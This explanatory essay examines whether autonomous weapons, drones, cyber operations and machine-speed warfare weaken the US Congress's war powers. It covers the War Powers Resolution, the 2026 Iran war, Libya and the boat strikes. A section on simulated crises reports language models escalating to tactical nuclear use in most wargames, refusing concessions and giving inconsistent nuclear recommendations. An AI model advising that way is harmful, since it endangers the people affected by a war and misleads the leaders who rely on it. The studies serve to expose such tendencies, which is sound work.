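# Do autonomous weapons and machine-speed AI warfare erode the US Congress's war powers?

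## What does US law require before a president takes the country to war?

The US Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to declare war. Do autonomous weapons and machine-speed warfare let presidents bypass that power by committing the country to a fight before Congress can act, or had law and politics already sidelined Congress?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. In an AI-enabled operation, AI helps to find, rank or plan targets, but people still order the strikes. The fear that either will weaken Congress rests on three separate claims: that AI makes war too fast for Congress, makes force too remote and low-risk to count as war, and makes force too opaque for Congress to oversee. Speed is a problem for the law's deadlines, remoteness for its definitions, and opacity for its reporting rules.

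### Who may start a war

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and control over federal spending, including military spending. Article II makes the president commander in chief. Lawyers disagree about where Congress's power ends and the president's begins, but they generally accept that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* treats that as close to the limit of what a president may do alone. It also points out that Congress has acted quickly in real emergencies, declaring war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorising force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

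Presidents of both parties have claimed much broader power to use force. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions state the executive branch's view of the president's legal powers, applies a two-part test. A president may use force without Congress's approval if he can reasonably determine that doing so serves a sufficiently important national interest, and that the operation's nature, scope and duration will fall short of a war in the constitutional sense. War in that sense means "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically ones that expose US personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, says that the executive branch deliberately leaves this threshold poorly defined.

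Critics understandably call the test permissive. The president applies both parts himself. The first rules out very little, since a president considering an air strike can nearly always name some national interest, and the second depends on a forecast he makes before the fighting starts. The test also measures war partly by the danger to American troops, so a president gains room to act as he takes troops out of danger. This matters a great deal for the claim about cheap and remote force.

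The office defends its test mainly from history. It argues that presidents have used force abroad for two centuries without prior approval, that Congress has mostly let them, and that the practice has therefore become part of the president's constitutional power. Anderson notes that scholars doubt both the history and the inference that Congress consents when it is silent. Even if one accepts the argument, presidential authority that grows when Congress acquiesces ought to shrink when majorities in both chambers vote against a war, whether or not the vote has the force of law.

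### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto and against the background of his unauthorised bombing of Cambodia. The statute works in stages. Before sending forces into hostilities, the president must consult Congress where possible. If Congress has not authorised the action, he must then send it a report within 48 hours of introducing forces in any of these ways:

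1. into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities;
2. into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, equipped for combat;
3. in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

Only the first of these starts the 60-day clock, so presidents have a reason not to say which one they are reporting under. Some administrations have later argued that their report fell under one of the other two (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*).

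The 60-day clock starts when the president submits the report or when the report is due, whichever comes first, so he cannot delay it by not reporting. After 60 days he must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised the operation. He can have up to 30 more days if he certifies that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw. The obligation to stop applies even if Congress does nothing.

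The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress may impose a 60-day limit, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, by the lawyers Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane. But the limit does not stop a president from starting hostilities, and most operations are much shorter than 60 days. In nearly 40 of the unclassified 48-hour reports collected by a New York University project, the president reported actual or imminent hostilities and gave his purpose as defence, protection or rescue. Thirty of those operations were over within a day or two. Congress was therefore learning of operations after the fact long before AI played any part in them.

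Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to withdraw forces from unauthorised hostilities whenever Congress so directs by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Most lawyers think that section 5(c) is therefore unconstitutional too, although no court has ruled on it. The law professor Michael Glennon has argued that the justices could treat it differently, because in matters of war Congress is exercising a power that the Constitution expressly gives it.

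Congress responded with a fast track for joint resolutions, which have the force of law and which, under these rules, a Senate minority cannot filibuster. But the president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A court decision about immigration law, rather than any weapon, has in practice left Congress needing a supermajority to stop a war, even though a president is supposed to need a majority of Congress to start one. The fast track also exists only in the Senate. The House still has expedited rules only for concurrent resolutions, which is why the two chambers so often vote on different kinds of measure.

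### What counts as hostilities

Both the clock and the order to withdraw depend on the word "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its 1973 report that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader. The term covered fighting and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

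The State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower working definition in a 1975 letter. It said hostilities exist when US units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing enemy units. Imminent hostilities, which also start the clock, require "a serious risk from hostile fire to the safety of United States forces". A tense standoff at sea is therefore hostilities under the committee's definition, but under the State Department's it is at most imminent hostilities, and only if US forces face that serious risk.

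Bridgeman and Finucane, in Just Security, think the committee's definition deserves much more weight than the 1975 letter's. The committee was writing for Congress before the law passed, while the letter came afterwards from the executive branch, which had tried to veto the law. They concede that Congress would have a stronger case if it had put the definition in the statute instead of leaving it in a committee report. Presidents have exploited that omission, including over Libya in 2011 and over strikes on alleged drug boats in 2025. In an older tactic that Finucane calls "salami-slicing", a president reports one continuing conflict as a series of separate incidents, each with its own clock. The Reagan administration did this while fighting Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987–88.

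### The statute in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign that used AI to help find targets. Congress had not authorised it. President Trump sent his 48-hour report on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. On 7 April he ordered a two-week ceasefire, later extended, and on 13 April the US military began a blockade of Iran's oil exports. On 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire. On 1 May, instead of withdrawing or claiming the extra 30 days, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

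This argument depends on the 1975 definition of hostilities as exchanges of fire, under which the clock no longer runs once the exchanges have stopped. The reading has some basis, because a law that tells presidents to end hostilities has to allow that hostilities can end, and a ceasefire is the usual way. The letter also conceded that hostilities had begun on 28 February and so had started the clock, a concession presidents normally avoid.

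Critics first reply that the blockade meets the House committee's definition of hostilities, because a blockade is a confrontation that works by the threat of force. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has itself called a blockade "a belligerent act". A group of senators made this argument to the OLC in June, in the *Letter to OLC* (2026) from Senator Kelly's office.

The case is closer under the State Department's definition, at least for the day Trump signed. On 19 April a US destroyer had fired on the Iranian-flagged ship *Toushka* and marines had seized it, but one ship firing to disable another is arguably not an exchange of fire. The argument became much harder to defend within days. On 4 May US forces protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six military speedboats. The next day General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs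 of Staff, said Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

Anderson raises what is probably the hardest objection to answer, and it does not depend on how much firing took place. The statute covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones, and the executive branch has long taken imminent hostilities to mean a serious risk from hostile fire. That risk plainly continued while a blockade was in place and Trump was threatening to resume the bombing at any moment. The administration also could not easily call the blockade a separate operation, because then it should have filed a new report, and it made none public. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that on 3 June the watchdogs began a legally required review of the war and acknowledged that it had run past 60 days, while officials still maintained that hostilities were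 over.

Nobody could make the administration accept any of this. Federal courts have dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without deciding who was right. Several judges have suggested that they might step in if Congress as a body, rather than a few members, had clearly opposed the president.

In June both chambers of Congress passed H. Con. Res. 86, a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran. The House passed it by 215 to 208 on 3 June. The Senate adopted it by 50 to 48 on 23 June, with four Republicans in favour, according to The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026). It was the first resolution under section 5(c) to pass both chambers. After *Chadha* it probably did not bind the president, though legal experts disagree on that. Its main legal value is that it makes it harder to argue that Congress acquiesced in the war. Just Security places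 Trump at the "lowest ebb" of his authority, a phrase from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case. It describes a president who acts against the will of Congress and has only his own constitutional powers to rely on.

Trump did not comply. He had reached a memorandum with Iran on 17 June, but it broke down within weeks, and US forces struck Iran again on 7 July. In a notice to Congress dated 10 July, the administration described the strikes as "defensive" and "limited", Roll Call reported. The same day, Trump announced on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER", and on 13 July he reinstated the blockade. The administration regarded the notice as opening a new 60-day window (Zengerle, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff replied that a claim to 60 more days had "no foundation in law" (Senator Schiff's office, *Sen. Schiff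 Files New War Powers Resolution After Collapse of U.S.-Iran Ceasefire*, 2026).

If the administration is right, a president can avoid ever reaching day 60 by alternating strikes with ceasefires. In this case, even the new 60-day window ran out in early September, and the war continued. In mid-September the House voted for a third time to end the war, by 220 to 204, according to AP's *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). On 24 September the Senate rejected, by 50 votes to 49, a resolution that the House had passed in July, according to Zengerle's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, has sued to have the war declared unconstitutional, as Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*.

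By then the two chambers had voted on the war more than a dozen times. Congress had time to act, but it lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Following the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of those majorities. They also cannot overcome a Senate filibuster alone. Their best lever is the war's funding. Trump has asked for an additional $67 billion for the war, and The Jerusalem Post's *Can a new Congress end the United States' war with Iran?* describes how a Democratic majority could write a ban on war funding into budget bills, which he could veto only at the risk of a government shutdown.

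As of 4 December 2026, there was no peace deal and the blockade was still in force. US forces had redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, and had destroyed Iranian mine-laying sea drones on 29 November and 3 December. The 1975 definition of hostilities describes opposing units exchanging fire, which does not settle whether destroying an uncrewed drone counts.

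## Did drones and cyber operations weaken Congress's role before AI?

In 2011, when the United States was bombing Libya, government lawyers argued over whether drone strikes counted as hostilities. People flew those drones by remote control, so they were not autonomous weapons, but both raise the question of whether a president needs Congress's approval for a campaign that puts hardly any Americans in danger.

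### Libya, 2011

The United States and its allies began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya on 19 March 2011, under a UN Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Congress had not authorised any part of the campaign. President Obama sent it a 48-hour report, which gave him until 20 May to get authorisation or end the operation. On 4 April the US military moved into a supporting role under NATO, mostly refuelling and intelligence, but it kept striking air defences and soon sent armed Predator drones.

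As the deadline approached, the administration's lawyers split. Caroline Krass, acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer, advised Obama that the operation amounted to hostilities and that he had to end it or scale it back. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, disagreed. Fox News reported that the dispute was partly over whether firing missiles from drones counted as hostilities. Obama sided with Bauer and Koh, and the strikes continued.

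In *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011), Jack Goldsmith, who had run the Office of Legal Counsel, objected to both the process and the result. Normally the office collects other agencies' views and issues a legal opinion, which presidents rarely overrule. This time Krass gave her view informally, alongside the competing ones, and Obama chose among them. Goldsmith thinks a president who decides legal questions this way will tend to favor whichever reading permits his policy. In his later *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering*, he adds that Bauer and Koh developed their theory just before the decision.

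Koh accepted that Congress may impose a 60-day limit, according to Lawfare, so his case depended on the meaning of hostilities. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June that four features of the operation, taken together, kept it outside the 60-day rule (Koh (2011), *Libya and War Powers*):

- **Mission:** US forces were supporting a NATO operation with a narrow UN mandate.
- **Exposure:** there had been no US casualties, no serious threat of them, and no active exchanges of fire.
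- **Escalation:** without ground troops, the operation was unlikely to grow into a larger war.
- **Means:** since the handover to NATO, US forces had dropped a tiny fraction of the munitions they used in Kosovo in 1999.

Koh said the answer might have been different if any of the four factors had been missing, which makes his argument seem narrow. But his claim that the Congress of 1973 was "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces" is much broader, because if the statute exists to protect American troops, their exposure is the factor that matters most. Koh also measured the risk of escalation largely by ground troops and casualties.

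Congress did not answer clearly. John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, said on 1 June that Obama had met the statute's requirements, but later said the denial of hostilities did not pass the "straight-face test". John Kerry, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, defended Obama by saying that "No American is being shot at." But his committee approved a text declaring that the operations since 4 April, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", were hostilities and subject to the 60-day rule. The text never became law. The House voted 265 to 148 against ordering a withdrawal and, three weeks later, 295 to 123 against authorising the operation. The campaign lasted until the end of October.

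### The boat strikes, 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military began killing people on boats that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs. The White House reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 3 November. By then the military had carried out at least 15 strikes and killed at least 65 people.

Shortly before the deadline, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. His office had taken the opposite position over Libya. A senior official told the Washington Examiner and other reporters that even on its broadest reading, the statute applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way" (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*). The official said these strikes came "largely" from unmanned aircraft,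 launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone.

The 2025 argument kept one of Koh's four factors and dropped the other three. In 2011 a critic at the Cato Institute mocked Koh's Libya theory as meaning that there are no hostilities if "they can't hit you back". That was a little unfair to Koh, but it describes the 2025 argument almost exactly. The difference becomes important as a campaign grows, because more strikes and deaths eventually count against the president under Koh's test but make no difference under the later one so long as the people being killed cannot shoot back. A year after the first strike, the death toll had reached at least 227, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026).

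The administration also had to reconcile its denial of hostilities with its own report of the first strike. Obama could say that the Libya operation had changed on 4 April, when NATO took over, but nothing comparable happened to the boat campaign between September and November. Just Security points out that the White House could not have reported the first strike on any ground other than hostilities, because a strike in international waters puts no troops into a foreign country. The administration was also claiming to be in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which is hard to reconcile with denying hostilities, because "hostilities" is the broader term.

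In one respect, Trump's lawyers had better facts than Obama's. Unlike Libya, which had air defences, the boats posed no threat to US forces, so there was no exchange of fire to meet the 1975 definition of hostilities.

Besides affecting the clock, the argument could let a president dismiss a fast-track resolution removing forces from "hostilities" as irrelevant to strikes of this kind, Just Security warns in *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

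### Are low-risk strikes hostilities?

There is a good deal of evidence that the War Powers Resolution covers air strikes. Clement Zablocki, one of its main architects, said that the Nixon administration's insistence on continuing to bomb Cambodia "really helped" the bill. It is hard to believe that the same Congress meant to leave out air strikes. Still, the bombers over Cambodia had crews, so the history is weaker evidence about uncrewed aircraft. Koh could also cite Senator Jacob Javits, a principal sponsor, who had admitted that the term "hostilities" was vague and said that the president would decide how to apply it.

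Later Congresses were more specific about what counts as hostilities. In 2019 both chambers passed a resolution to end US involvement in Yemen's civil war, and the resolution counted refuelling other countries' warplanes in flight as hostilities. In 2020, after a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, they passed another that counted that strike as hostilities, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. Trump vetoed both, and Congress could not override him, as Ma recounts in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities*. The definitions therefore have no legal force, but they make it difficult to argue that Congress has accepted the executive's reading of the term.

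Presidents' own reports are probably the best evidence that strikes can count as hostilities even when US forces are in little danger. Clinton reported cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama reported strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Just Security counts all of these as reports of hostilities. But the operations were all brief, so no president had to concede that a long campaign of such strikes must stop after 60 days. The boat campaign lasted long enough to raise the question of the 60-day limit, and that was when the administration changed its position.

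### A campaign fought only by autonomous weapons

Suppose a president attacks an armed group overseas for six months with autonomous weapons launched from uncrewed ships, and no American comes within range of the enemy. Would the War Powers Resolution apply?

The War Powers Resolution applies only if the president introduces "United States Armed Forces". Jensen (2014), in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, concludes that this phrase means people. One clause refers to "members" of the armed forces, and in the 1973 debates legislators repeatedly spoke of "troops" and, in one case, "sons". Jensen acknowledges that a 1966 agreement between the United States and South Korea had distinguished the US armed forces from their members, so Congress could have written "members" throughout if it had meant only people. He still thinks the evidence favours the narrower reading, partly because presidents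 had never treated drones as armed forces in their reports.

That last point is out of date. The White House reported the first boat strike in a campaign it described as largely unmanned. The cruise missiles of 1998 also make the narrow reading harder to defend, since a cruise missile carries no crew and needs no pilot. If Clinton introduced armed forces into hostilities by firing them, a president who launches an autonomous weapon presumably does too.

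The next obstacle is the requirement for an exchange of fire, which is not met if the group cannot shoot back. If the group shoots down some of the machines, the answer depends on whether the machines together count as a "unit" of the armed forces, a question there was no reason to address in the 1975 letter. This hardly matters under the House committee's definition, which counts actual fighting as hostilities no matter who or what is doing it.

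No Americans are in danger in this example, so under the boat-strike theory the president could continue indefinitely. Koh's theory would not allow that, because removing all Americans from the fighting would satisfy only part of his test. The means must also be limited, and six months of heavy bombing would be hard to describe that way. Koh himself contrasted Libya with Kosovo, where US aircraft delivered more than 23,000 weapons.

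The answer would be different against an enemy that could retaliate. Iran killed 13 US service members in the 2026 war, and it would have had every reason to hit US bases even if only machines had attacked it. That danger would amount to imminent hostilities even under the executive's definition. The boat-strike theory is therefore most useful to a president fighting people who cannot retaliate. Jensen's examples are of this type: a fleet of 100 drones, flown by pilots in Nevada, that attacks insurgents threatening a friendly government, or autonomous sentry guns that protect the government's buildings. He expected presidents to report neither.

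### Did the technology make the difference?

Dickinson (2018), in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, argues that drones weakened Congress's role in two ways. The familiar argument is that voters and legislators pay less attention to a war in which few Americans die, so a president takes less political risk by starting one alone. Her more original argument is that replacing personnel with drones makes it easier for government lawyers to say that an operation falls below the Office of Legal Counsel's threshold for war. Using contractors also makes this easier, because the official casualty count leaves them out.

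Dickinson traces this through three campaigns. In Kosovo in 1999, the United States and its allies bombed for 78 days without a combat death. Clinton's lawyers argued that the campaign could run past the 60-day clock because Congress had authorised it by funding it, not because it had cost no lives in combat. For Libya in 2011, Obama's lawyers cited Kosovo as a precedent for low-risk operations that need no approval. Drones were doing much more of the fighting by then, and carried out 145 strikes in Libya, nearly half the US total. In the campaign against the Islamic State from 2014, the administration relied on authorisations that Congress had passed years earlier for other enemies. Dickinson worries that a future administration could drop even that and rely on low risk alone, as nearly happened with the boat strikes.

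Her evidence is stronger for Libya than for the other two cases. In Kosovo, pilots flew the strikes and drones were used only for surveillance. Against the Islamic State, drones accounted for about 15 per cent of strikes, and the legal argument did not depend on them. Presidents had also denied that US forces were in hostilities long before these campaigns. In 1981 US and Libyan jets shot at each other over the Gulf of Sidra, and the Reagan administration said this did not count as hostilities because it expected no further Libyan action. It also denied that there were hostilities in Lebanon in 1983, where attackers had killed four marines. Government lawyers could make that argument without drones, although drones plainly made it easier to defend.

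The Libya and boat-strike arguments both appeared because 60 days had passed and the president wanted to continue. Speed played no part, and neither campaign was secret.

### Cyber operations

A cyber operation fits the War Powers Resolution even less well than a drone strike. The operator may never leave the United States, only data has to cross a border, and there may be no shooting. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges. Jensen notes that an air raid with the same result would surely have raised the question of war powers. Neither George W. Bush nor Obama reported the operation to Congress under the resolution.

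Congress asked the Pentagon how the War Powers Resolution applies to cyber operations. The Pentagon replied in 2011 that such operations might not introduce armed forces "personnel" into the area of hostilities, though the word "personnel" does not appear in the resolution's trigger. It acknowledged that a cyber operation could be part of a larger operation that required a report. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Deeks (2020) thinks that cyber operations will almost never amount to war in the constitutional sense as the executive branch defines it. She quotes the law professor Matthew Waxman, who writes that if war powers are mainly about risks to American lives, cyberattacks "would barely register at all".

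Congress wrote new statutes for cyber operations instead of extending the old one. Section 954 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012 affirmed that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction, subject to the law of armed conflict and the War Powers Resolution. This settled very little, because an operation can be subject to the Resolution without triggering its requirements.

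Section 1642 of the defence act for 2019 went further by allowing the president and the defence secretary to order US Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. They must first determine that the country is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States in cyberspace. Deeks regards this as a very narrow advance authorisation to use force.

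The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of such an operation within 48 hours. That resembles the 48-hour report, but Section 1642 sets no 60-day deadline for ending the operation. The foreign affairs committees receive only an annual account of the attacks on the United States. Congress has had some trouble obtaining the policy that governs these operations, but it otherwise gets regular information. The president does not have to come back to Congress for approval.

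Advance permission can also work as a limit. Deeks points out that because Section 1642 names four countries, the military must identify the attacker before relying on it. An autonomous system that struck back without doing so would not be covered. But a president could still claim that his constitutional powers authorized the strike, reviving an argument Congress has been having since 1973.

Jensen would amend the War Powers Resolution to cover military "personnel, supplies or capabilities" and any use of them that violates another country's sovereignty. This would cover Stuxnet and the hypothetical autonomous campaign. It might also cover many minor intrusions into foreign networks, and Congress may well prefer a quarterly summary of those to a formal report on each.

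In cyberspace, Congress mostly chose to delegate, deciding which adversaries to name and which committees to inform. It made no such decision about drones. Presidents narrowed the meaning of hostilities, and Congress objected in a committee text and two vetoed resolutions but never wrote its own definition into law. Congress still had chances to act. In 2011 the House refused both to authorise the Libya campaign and to order a withdrawal. If a president objected, Congress would now need veto-proof majorities to change course on either cyber operations or drones.

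## Could autonomous systems start or widen a war before Congress can act?

The argument from speed is that autonomous systems could start a war before anyone has time to call a vote, whereas drones and cyber operations weakened Congress gradually, through legal arguments that lasted for months. Such a war could start in three ways. A machine could open fire under rules the president approved in advance. Two countries' automated systems could keep reacting to each other until the countries were at war. Or people could stay in charge but decide too hastily because the machines around them work so fast.

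The relevant events and deadlines range from a second to three months:

| Event or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| A US cyber defence tool inspects three million packets of data | 1 second |
| A missile from a submarine near the coast reaches the United States | roughly 10 to 15 minutes |
| A land-based missile from Russia reaches the United States | about 30 minutes |
| Trump's order to attack Iran in 2026 leads to the first strikes | about 10 hours |
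| The president must report hostilities to Congress | 48 hours |
| US forces build up before the Iran war | 33 days |
| The president must end hostilities that Congress has not authorised | 60 days, or up to 90 |

Congress cannot debate and vote while a missile is in the air, and it does not have to, because the president has the power to repel attacks. Speed therefore threatens Congress's power in two situations. The first is when a machine responds to an attack that is not real, or responds far too strongly to a real one. The second is when a president uses a system built for emergencies to start a war that could have waited for a vote.

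### Letting a machine decide

The law professor Ashley Deeks uses "delegation of war initiation" to mean letting a machine that follows preset rules take an action that starts a war. Her main example is defence against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, so the defender has less time to work out where they are going. She argues that governments may come to see autonomy as necessary against such attacks and other forms of "hyperwar", combat too fast for people to direct.

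She gives two more examples in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. A government could let its nuclear command system decide when an attack is imminent and launch in response. It could also let a cyber system respond to an attack on a military base by triggering previously planted malicious code that physically damages the attacker.

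A machine that only shoots down an incoming missile does not start a war, but one that strikes back at the attacker's forces or territory raises a constitutional question. Even then, the executive branch has a good argument that the machine has done only what the president could have done without a vote in Congress, provided the attack is real and the response is proportionate.

But somebody has to judge whether the attack is real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the system had been able to launch missiles by itself, it might have started a nuclear war by responding to an attack that wasn't happening.

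The machine would act in seconds, but officials would probably spend months or years building it, testing it and writing its rules. Congress could use that time to forbid the delegation or limit it, but only if it knew about the plan, and it might not. For this kind of delegation, secrecy therefore looks like a bigger obstacle to Congress than speed. Deeks's longer article on the subject, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, finds gaps in what Congress, and even presidents, know about existing delegations. Presidents have also sometimes resisted seemingly reasonable limits on delegating decisions that could lead to armed conflict.

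### Flash war

A flash war is rapid, unintended escalation between automated systems that react to each other. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an unplanned stock-market fall in which trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent during the day. Much of the drop happened within minutes, and the index then recovered most of the loss.

Deeks describes how something similar might happen in cyberspace. Attacks on networks can move faster than people can react, so armed forces automate their defences. One Pentagon tool, Tutelage, inspects the three million packets per second shown in the table. The National Security Agency has reportedly gone further, and at least tried to develop a system that would detect an attack, stop it and launch a counterattack by itself.

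An automatic counterattack could easily go wrong. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, worried that one might accidentally crash an airliner. Attackers also tend to route their operations through other people's computers, so the counterattack might hit an uninvolved country, which might then retaliate. If the damage were serious enough, that country could claim a right to use force in self-defence. A third country could deliberately provoke such an exchange between two of its enemies.

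Some scholars think these fears are overblown. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan point out that states have rarely escalated in cyberspace. A government that wants to retaliate may lack access to the right network when it needs it, and leaders are often reluctant to respond at all. Deeks replies that autonomy could weaken these restraints. Autonomous tools might break into networks faster and with less preparation. They would also make it harder for a government to signal its intentions, and might behave unpredictably when they meet another country's autonomous tools.

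The sceptics have the better evidence so far, since no known war has started this way. But most of that evidence comes from operations that people controlled, so it is less relevant to the systems Deeks has in mind. Her argument explains how a crisis could start better than it explains how a war could. Even after a very fast exchange of cyberattacks, leaders would normally still have to decide whether to send bombers, and they need not decide within seconds.

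The risk is more direct when armed automated systems operate near an enemy. During a ceasefire like the one with Iran in April 2026, an exchange of fire between US and Iranian drones could restart the fighting before either government knew who had fired first.

The comparison with the stock market understates some risks of automated warfare and overstates others. A five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the 2010 crash, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades, but no neutral operator can pause a war and nobody can undo a missile strike. However, trading programs interact constantly, while weapons mostly sit idle and run out of ammunition when used, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep them from firing by mistake. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact in ways their designers did not expect, but it isn't evidence of how often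 weapons would do so.

### AI in simulated crises

Leaders may also take advice from AI during a crisis, and several researchers have tested whether language models would push them towards escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

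At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with a fixed final turn. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The GPT-5.2 results seem the most relevant to speed, but the deadline limited the number of turns, so the experiment tested how a model behaves when it is about to lose rather than when it has little time to think.

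The rules of the game probably explain some of the escalation. The side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, whereas real leaders can win a confrontation and still lose a city. The simulation also included random accidents that made a chosen action more extreme. Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks happened because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

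The results of a much larger test look far more reassuring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened to use them much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

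The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Payne's results are per game, with about 31 decisions in each on average, while the benchmark's are per answer. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions, each independent of the others, a 31-decision game would have a nearly even chance of including at least one nuclear strike. The scoring rules and the back-and-forth between players may help to explain the large gap that remains.

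These models' inconsistency is probably the most worrying result for anyone thinking of using them as advisers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would be more consistent or more restrained.

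Earlier experiments are now mostly of historical interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found escalation in all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results for 12 newer models.

Simulations like these can expose bad tendencies in a model before a government relies on it. They cannot show how likely a real command system is to start a war, because a real system includes officers, procedures, classified information and software configured for the job. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a president with little time sees a short list of options that a model helped to write and that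 includes a nuclear threat.

### Nuclear weapons already work this way

Long before modern AI, the need to act quickly had already taken one decision about war away from Congress. The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

If satellites and radar detected incoming missiles, officers would assess the warning and contact the president. A military aide stays near him with a briefcase containing the strike options. The president would choose one and use codes on a card to prove his identity to a military command centre, which would send the order to the launch crews. Advisers may join the call, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, but otherwise their job is to confirm that the order is genuine, even if they think it unwise. Crews can launch land-based missiles within minutes, and nobody can recall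 the missiles after launch.

The usual justification is that the president might have ten minutes or less to decide before enemy warheads destroyed the American missiles in their silos. Critics reply that submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. On that view, the deadline exists partly because the United States chooses to keep the option of launching its silo-based missiles before they are hit. The same may prove true of hypersonic weapons, since how quickly a country has to respond depends partly on how well its forces can survive an attack.

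Even ten minutes might be too long if the first strike killed the president or cut his communications. President Eisenhower therefore authorized seven military officials in advance to launch nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in an emergency. The arrangement remained secret for decades. Deeks sees such delegations as a precedent for handing decisions to machines, and many of her objections apply to both. The person or system acting for the president may not do what he would have wanted, and the public may find it harder to tell who made the decision. But an officer who doubted a warning could wait or ask for confirmation, while a machine would do so only if someone had designed it to.

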